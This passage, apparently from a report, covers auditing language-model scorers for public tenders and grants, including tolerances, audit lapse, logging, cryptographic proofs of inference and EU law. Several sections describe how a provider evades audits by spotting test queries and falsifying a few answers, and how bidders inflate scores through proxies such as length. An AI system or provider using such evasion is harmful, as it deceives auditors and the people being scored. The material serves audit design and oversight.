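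A stricter tolerance helps, but halving it roughly quadruples the number of test applications needed. Having people score the close contests often costs less. If two bids differ by at most 30 points on each of the three criteria and on length, the possible error is 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 points. The agency could announce that people will score the bids whenever the model's lead is smaller than that. This would happen in about 15% of the two-bid competitions. If the model's totals also vary from run to run, the limit has to be higher.

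The vendor should not set the tolerance, because a loose one makes its product easier to sell. The agency has a similar conflict of interest once it has paid for the system, but it must also answer for the award. It is probably best for the agency to propose a tolerance, justify it using past competitions, and have an independent audit office approve it before testing starts.

That approval doesn't change the law, so a losing bidder who can show that the published weights would have made it the winner still has a strong complaint, even if the scorer was within tolerance. The 2014 directive allows buyers to publish a range for each weight, such as 48% to 52% for quality, and an EU buyer could reduce this risk by doing so. Bidders would then know about the imprecision before they prepared their bids.

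### Why a passed audit lapses

The most obvious reason a verdict can become invalid is that an update to the model or the prompt can change the weights without the agency's knowledge. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

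New kinds of applicant can invalidate an audit even if the scorer stays the same. Suppose small firms start to bid, and their proposals are short regardless of quality. If length now rises by only 0.2 points for each point of quality, a regression on the new bids gives the faulty scorer a quality weight of 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the scorer no longer passes on quality. Tests that use controlled changes are less vulnerable, but their results also apply only to bids similar to the ones tested.

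Applicants also learn what raises their scores. A firm that bids often can compare its totals and notice that longer proposals do better, and it can use a language model to lengthen its proposals with almost no effort. If every bidder reaches the maximum length, length no longer separates them, but quality still has a weight of only 0.35. Bidders may also discover features that raise scores but that nobody used at the time of the audit, such as the stock sentence in Walsh and Ivan's experiment. Before an agency publishes its audit, it should fix any proxies in the model, because bidders could otherwise use the audit to raise their scores.

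Finally, the tested system may not be the one that scores real bids. This can happen by accident, for example if the live system cuts off long proposals and the test system doesn't. It can also be deliberate. Godinot and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, and repeatedly ran the same searches to delete those advertisements before the regulators could find them.

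A provider may need to falsify very few answers. In a fairness audit with 400 test cases split equally between two groups, Godinot and colleagues calculate that changing two answers can hide a difference of one percentage point. An auditor can look for such changes with cases whose true answers are already known, for example from the public service. If the provider changes m of n answers and can't recognise the k known cases, the chance of catching it is

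1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 20 known cases, the auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting a change if the provider altered two of the 400 answers, and an 88% chance if it altered 40. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose that the provider answer a much larger set of cases without learning which answers the auditor retrieves, so that it would have to falsify many more answers to hide the same fault.

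### Keeping the audited scorer in place

The agency should record exactly what the auditor tested, including the model version, the prompt, the settings and the code that prepares each bid. A product name isn't enough, because a vendor can change the model behind it. A model that the agency runs on its own computers is easier to keep unchanged, and it remains available if a bidder sues years later.

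If the agency logs every input and output, including outputs it discards, the auditor can rescore old bids with the current model and compare the totals. Comparing only the average could miss a change in weights, since a lower weight on quality and a higher one on price may cancel out. A better test is to regress the change in each bid's total (new minus old) on its sub-scores. If the weight on quality has fallen by 0.05, the change in total will fall by 0.05 points for each point of quality. With 400 bids and random variation of 2 points in each total, the standard error is about 0.01, small enough to detect such a change.

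Mixing test applications into live rounds makes it harder to treat them differently. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it knows all the queries before it has to answer. An agency could add a few altered versions of an old bid to each round and pool the results over many rounds, provided that the scorer doesn't change in between. The agency would have to remove these test bids before ranking the real ones. It would also have to leave them out of the price calculation, because on a proportional scale a cheap invented bid would lower the price sub-score of every real one.

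Different changes call for different tests.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt or settings | All controlled changes |
| Weights in the notice | All controlled changes, against the new weights |
| Kinds of applicant | Controlled changes on bids from the new group |
| Applicants' habits, such as a rise in average length | Controlled changes in that feature |
| Code that applies the weights | Recalculation and bids with known totals |

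### Proving which model produced a score

A losing bidder may not trust the agency's own log. A cryptographic commitment, which is a short fingerprint of a large file such as a model's parameters, offers some protection because an altered file no longer matches it. The agency can publish an ordinary fingerprint of the model, prompt and settings before it opens the bids, at almost no cost. An auditor can later confirm that the files haven't changed, but not that they produced the scores.

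A zero-knowledge proof can also establish that, by showing that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input without revealing the model's parameters. In *NanoZK* (2026), the person checking the proof also compares the commitment with the model identity the provider announced.

These proofs take a lot of computing time to create, though less than they used to. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output from a model with 13 billion parameters, because each new token needed a separate proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that newer systems prove a whole generated text at once, and lists a commercial system, Attestable, that handles the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second on one processor.

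Proving a scorer's computation takes less work if the scorer returns only a total than if it writes a long justification. Xia and colleagues report that a 13-billion-parameter model's single pass over 2,048 tokens takes 803 seconds to prove. If the time grows in proportion to length, a proposal of 20,000 tokens would take a little over two hours. Four bids of that length for a large contract would take about nine hours, which is practical, but 2,000 grant applications would occupy one processor for about six months. Long documents may also need more memory than the processor has.

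Lighter methods check less of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a protocol that opens only the values along a path through the network. The protocol commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof. A single check could presumably miss a small deviation outside the path.

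Proofs could also connect the audit to the deployed model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to certify how well a committed model performs on inputs an auditor chose. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds to create and less than half a second to check. A vendor could use a similar proof to show that the committed model produced the audit's results.

The cryptographic checks don't show that the weights are lawful, because the faulty scorer would pass them too. The proof also has to cover the prompt and the full text of the bid, or the agency could change either one. And the agency must commit to the number of runs in advance, because otherwise it could run the scorer ten times, get a valid proof each time, and keep the total it prefers.

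Xia and colleagues describe alternatives that rely on other assumptions. Secure hardware is fast, but users have to trust the manufacturer. Having several providers repeat the calculation works if at least one of them is honest. For an agency that runs its own model, the simplest solution is to publish the fingerprint and let the auditor rerun a sample of the logged bids.

### Records and explanations the law requires

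The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. She had failed an automated credit check despite having a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

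In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be. Controlled changes provide this information. An agency with the faulty scorer could not comply by sending applicants the weights listed in its notice, because the scorer applied different ones. If trade secrets prevent an explanation, the matter can go to closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

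The ruling has limited reach in public scoring because it protects only individuals and concerns decisions made solely by automated means. A company that loses a tender can't rely on it, but a researcher whose fellowship application a model rejected before anyone read it would have a much better claim. Adding a human signature may not remove that claim, because the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it.

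As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must issue guidance on this by 2 September 2027.

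The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and access to essential public benefits. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Most bid scoring will probably fall outside these rules. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because a self-employed person might submit one, but it is high-risk if it in effect selects, excludes or evaluates the person instead of the proposal. A model that scores a freelance consultant's CV could therefore be covered, while one that scores a construction firm's technical plan would not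 be.

Grants are similar. The category for public benefits covers support that individuals need to take part in society or improve their standard of living, such as unemployment benefit and social housing. The draft excludes tools that assess companies' claims for reimbursement, and research grants don't resemble any of its examples of essential benefits. A fellowship that amounts to recruiting a researcher is harder to classify. The draft guidelines are also not binding, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported in May 2026 that it was unclear when the Commission would finish them.

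For ordinary tenders, the duty to keep records comes from procurement law. Article 84 of the EU's 2014 directive requires buyers to keep enough documentation to justify their decisions at every stage, for at least three years after the award. It doesn't mention prompts or model versions, but an agency that kept neither would struggle to justify a model's score. The AI Act's six months would often be too short. In the British nuclear case, the High Court used the evaluators' original entries to correct the scores in 2016, although the competition had ended in 2014.
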